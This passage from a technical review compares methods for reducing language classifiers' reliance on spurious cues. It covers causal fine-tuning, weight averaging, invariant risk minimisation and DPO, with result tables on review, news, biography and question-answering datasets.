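|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 30% | 6.8 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 7.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

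The gains rise in almost perfectly even steps, as the formula predicts for a fixed pair of classifiers. For Amazon, the scores imply that standard fine-tuning correctly classifies about 98% of aligned reviews and 44% of misaligned ones, compared with 97% and 52% for the causal method. The other rows can be calculated from these four numbers. The gains from weight averaging also grow with the shift, and grow more in the first two datasets, so this pattern is not evidence that causal reasoning is responsible.

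Every model was trained on data with a 90% correlation, so the experiment can't show how much the method hurts performance when the training data are unconfounded. Yu and colleagues also tested tags four and eight times as strong in the Amazon reviews. When the tag was right in 10% of test texts, the causal method trailed weight averaging by 3.4 points at the original strength, but led by 1.3 at four times the strength and by 0.1 at eight times. The researchers conclude that the causal method becomes the better choice under stronger shifts, but its advantage was small and didn't keep growing.

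The amount of training data had a clearer effect. The advantage over standard fine-tuning shrank as the dataset grew and was negligible at about 7,000 reviews per label. At a 90% correlation, about 700 of those reviews are misaligned, which was apparently enough for standard fine-tuning to do about as well. This agrees with Tu and colleagues' finding that pretrained models learn from counterexamples if they have enough of them.

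### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires neither a recorded confounder nor a named cue. It needs training data from at least two environments in which the spurious correlation has different strengths, such as two hospitals. The aim is to find features for which the same classifier is the best one in every environment. Searching for such features directly is too hard, so the practical version adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

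loss = Σ [ R_e(f) + λ ( dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1 )² ]

The sum runs over the environments, R_e is the average loss in environment e, and f is the classifier's score. Every score is multiplied by w, which stays at 1. If a slightly larger or smaller w would reduce the loss in one environment, the classifier is underconfident or overconfident there, and the penalty is above zero. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts in the sum.

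For example, suppose a cue agrees with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. A classifier that uses only the cue, trained on both together, will give its chosen label a probability of 80%. It is then overconfident in the first environment and too cautious in the second. The slopes are 0.139 and −0.139, so with λ = 100 the penalty is 3.8. Another classifier uses a real feature that is right 75% of the time in both environments. It has no penalty:

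| | Ordinary loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue, right 70% and 90% of the time | 1.00 | 3.84 | 4.84 |
| Real feature, right 75% of the time in both | 1.12 | 0 | 1.12 |

Standard training selects the cue because the cue gives a lower ordinary loss, whereas IRM selects the real feature. If the cue were right 80% of the time in both environments, its IRM penalty would also be zero, and IRM would select the cue too. IRM therefore depends on how much the correlation differs between environments, and it cannot detect a strong correlation that never varies.

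### Results with reversed cues

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on a frozen DistilBERT with a trainable final layer. They used Amazon book reviews labelled as helpful or not, AG-News, and IMDb film plots labelled as thriller or romance. In each dataset they created a spurious correlation in three ways.

For the label-generated cue, a program inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before common words, depending on the label. The inserted word matched the label in 70% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other. In the confounding condition, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word, and the word failed to match this variable in 1% of cases in one environment and 10% in the other. For selection bias, the researchers chose texts whose length or star rating matched the label in 70% or 90% of cases, without inserting any words. The test data completely reversed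 each correlation.

"Cost" in the table is the accuracy IRM lost on texts with the same correlation as the training data. All figures except those in the first two columns are in points.

| Source of the correlation | Dataset | Standard training, cue reversed | IRM, cue reversed | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Amazon books | 11.7% | 67.2% | 55.5 | 5.6 |
| Label | AG-News | 41.7% | 79.8% | 38.1 | 4.1 |
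| Label | IMDb plots | 14.7% | 72.8% | 58.1 | 2.2 |
| Confounder | Amazon books | 50.1% | 63.8% | 13.7 | 3.6 |
| Confounder | AG-News | 24.4% | 69.9% | 45.5 | 11.7 |
| Confounder | IMDb plots | 62.2% | 69.1% | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| Selection | Amazon books | 54.4% | 72.1% | 17.7 | 5.5 |
| Selection | AG-News | 75.6% | 83.6% | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| Selection | IMDb plots | 20.9% | 70.1% | 49.2 | 7.8 |

IRM helped in all nine cases, and the gain was mostly larger where standard training did worse. This was mainly because IRM's accuracy varied much less than standard training's, staying between 64% and 84%.

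Grunenwald and colleagues also varied the difference between the environments while keeping the average strength of the correlation fixed. When the environments are identical, IRM has no difference to use and behaves like standard training. A small difference was often enough for IRM to start reducing the model's reliance on the cue, and accuracy on reversed texts tended to increase as the difference widened. These results show how different the environments need to be, but not whether IRM helps more when the overall correlation is stronger.

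Their experiment with label noise is a closer test of that question. In the main tests with label-generated cues, they changed 20% of the training labels at random before inserting the words. Even a perfect reader would agree with only 80% of those labels, and the inserted word also agreed with 80% on average. Adding more noise makes the real evidence less reliable without changing the cue's reliability. The table gives IRM's gain on reversed texts in points, with λ = 100.

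| Labels changed at random | 0% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated cue, Amazon books | 26.4 | 42.3 | 56.0 | 61.1 |
| Label-generated cue, AG-News | −7.4 | 13.7 | 39.2 | 49.6 |
| Label-generated cue, IMDb plots | 16.9 | 36.6 | 58.4 | 66.3 |
| Selection bias, Amazon books | 15.6 | 22.8 | 40.3 | 40.0 |
| Selection bias, AG-News | 7.7 | 26.1 | 37.5 | 41.3 |
| Selection bias, IMDb plots | 16.5 | 32.0 | 47.7 | 55.9 |

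The gain grows in every row, except for a tiny dip at the end of one, because standard training gets less accurate while IRM's accuracy stays about the same. This is good evidence that debiasing helps more when a cue becomes stronger relative to the real evidence. The figures average over two strengths of the correlation, and separate results for each would have been more informative. For the confounding condition, the same table shows standard training as more accurate than IRM at every noise level. This contradicts the paper's text and its main results, so those figures are probably mistaken.

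These experiments favour IRM in two respects. First, the frozen network can't change its representation of the cue, and such changes were the main source of the shortcut in Chew and colleagues' RoBERTa model. A fully fine-tuned network might satisfy the penalty without becoming more robust. Second, the environments were built to differ in exactly the way IRM needs. Grunenwald and colleagues note that Dranker and colleagues found little benefit in NLI with MNLI's genres as environments, and more with environments built to differ in a known bias.

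When the label causes the text, as in film reviews, IRM also needs the label frequencies to stay the same across environments. If a review contains equally strong evidence for both labels, the best estimate of the chance that it is positive is 50% in an environment where half of all reviews are positive, and 80% in one where 80% are. So no single classifier is best in both environments, even without a spurious cue.

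### Gender in biographies and actors in reviews

Grunenwald and colleagues tested a naturally occurring correlation using Bias in Bios, the biographies from the SHIFT experiment. They paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one. In one training environment, 99% of people had the gender typical of their profession, and in the other, 80% did. In the test set, everyone had the less typical gender. They also changed 25% of the training labels, because otherwise professional vocabulary would have been much more useful than gender for predicting the profession.

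Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43.35% to 78.78%. The gain was 43.9 points for the five pairs whose biographies were most similar, as measured with DistilBERT, and 26.9 points for the five least similar. Biographies from similar professions contain less evidence to tell the professions apart, so standard training relies more on gender. For physicians and nurses, accuracy rose from 35.0% to 83.6%. For rappers and paralegals, standard training reached 77.3%, and IRM raised it to 86.9%.

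The result depends on more than how similar the professions are. Attorneys and paralegals were the most similar pair, yet IRM reached only 47.1%, below chance. In a single run with six professions instead of two, standard training reached 70.6% even with the gender correlation reversed, perhaps because some professions had such distinctive vocabulary.

The results were less favourable on ActorCorr, the film reviews with actors' names planted in them. Morgan Freeman's name was paired with positive reviews and Adam Sandler's with negative ones. Names were added to 5% of the training reviews, and the pairing held every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other.

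| Test reviews | Standard training | IRM (λ = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Name agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Original review | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name is misleading | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM gained 9.7 points when the name was misleading but lost 4.3 on the original reviews. If only 5% of new reviews contained one of these names, IRM would lower overall accuracy even if the name were misleading every time. A weaker penalty (λ = 10) avoided this loss and raised average accuracy over the three versions from 73.9% to 74.5%, but it recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy lost to misleading names.

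The averages also hide that IRM overcorrected for Adam Sandler's name and undercorrected for Morgan Freeman's. At λ = 100, Sandler's name raised accuracy on positive reviews by 5.1 points, while Freeman's still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points. This may be because DistilBERT already had different associations with the two names.

Grunenwald and colleagues repeated this test with names in 10% and 25% of the training reviews. Under standard training, misleading names lowered performance by 18.6 points at 5%, 16.0 at 10% and 29.1 at 25%. IRM with λ = 50 reduced these losses by 10.4, 8.9 and 17.6 points. The benefit was largest at 25%, but smaller at 10% than at 5%. The names agreed with the label at the same rate throughout, so the test varied how common the cue was but not how reliable it was.

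### Post-training large models

Shuieh and colleagues also compared training methods in their Llama experiments, with the spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples. Their results show whether the choice of training method matters more at the higher level, though they did not test any method designed for debiasing. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the correct answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to make a correct answer more likely relative to an incorrect one. The table gives accuracy averaged over three models, and DPO's lead in points.

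| Task and spurious pattern | Supervised, 10% → 90% | DPO, 10% → 90% | DPO's lead, 10% → 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: correct answers contain certain words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 22.4 → 21.4 |
| Arithmetic: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 24.9 → 13.6 |
| Questions: correct answers contain certain words | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | −16.1 → −16.2 |
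| Questions: correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | −8.8 → −12.1 |
| Questions: answer comes late in the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | −13.4 → −1.9 |
| Questions: the right response is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | −15.6 → 17.6 |
| Instructions: only three words allowed | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 1.6 → 4.2 |

DPO's lead over supervised training grew on three tasks and shrank or hardly changed on the other four. On two further instruction tasks, most models scored close to zero. DPO's largest improvement over supervised training came when "no answer" was the correct response to 90% of the training questions. Under supervised training, this pattern lowered accuracy most for the largest model, from 47.2% to 7.0%.

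DPO may be stable here because it changed the models less, and so taught them fewer of the data's spurious correlations. Supervised training went through the data three times at a learning rate of 0.00002, whereas DPO went through it once at 0.000003. DPO's accuracy on the question tasks was also close to 30% almost regardless of the pattern, as one would expect if training had barely changed the models.

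### Where the gain grows

The studies agree most when the experimenter changes the test data. The table gives the gain over standard training at the lowest and highest levels tested.

| What increased | Method | Gain at lowest level | Gain at highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between training and test correlation, 0 to 1.6 (Twitter) | Back-door adjustment | About −2 | About 20 |
| Share of test texts with a misleading tag, 10% to 90% (websites) | Causal fine-tuning | −0.8 | 11.4 |
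| Share of test texts with a misleading tag, 10% to 90% (websites) | Weight averaging | −0.1 | 9.6 |
| Wrong training labels, 0% to 25% (average of six tests) | IRM | 12.6 | 52.4 |
| Training reviews with a planted name, 5% to 25% (misleading names only) | IRM | 10.4 | 17.6 |

Much or all of the rise in the first three rows comes from testing on more misaligned texts, and weight averaging produces it too, although it isn't a causal method. The last two rows concern the training data, so they bear more directly on the claim. They suggest that debiasing helps more when real evidence is weak or the cue is common. They don't show what happens as the cue's agreement with the label rises from 50% to 99%, which would require retraining at each level. Results on the parliamentary speeches suggest that the benefit of adjustment collapses when the agreement is perfect.

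A developer can estimate whether a debiasing method is worthwhile from each model's accuracy on aligned texts, where the spurious cue points to the correct label, and on misaligned texts, where it points to the wrong one. In Yu and colleagues' website experiment, causal fine-tuning gained about 13 points on misaligned texts and lost about 2.3 on aligned ones, so it improves overall accuracy if the tag is right in fewer than 85% of new texts. On reviews that contain one of the two actors' names, IRM with λ = 100 gained 9.7 points on misaligned texts and lost 14.4 on aligned ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if the name is misleading in at least 60% of such reviews.
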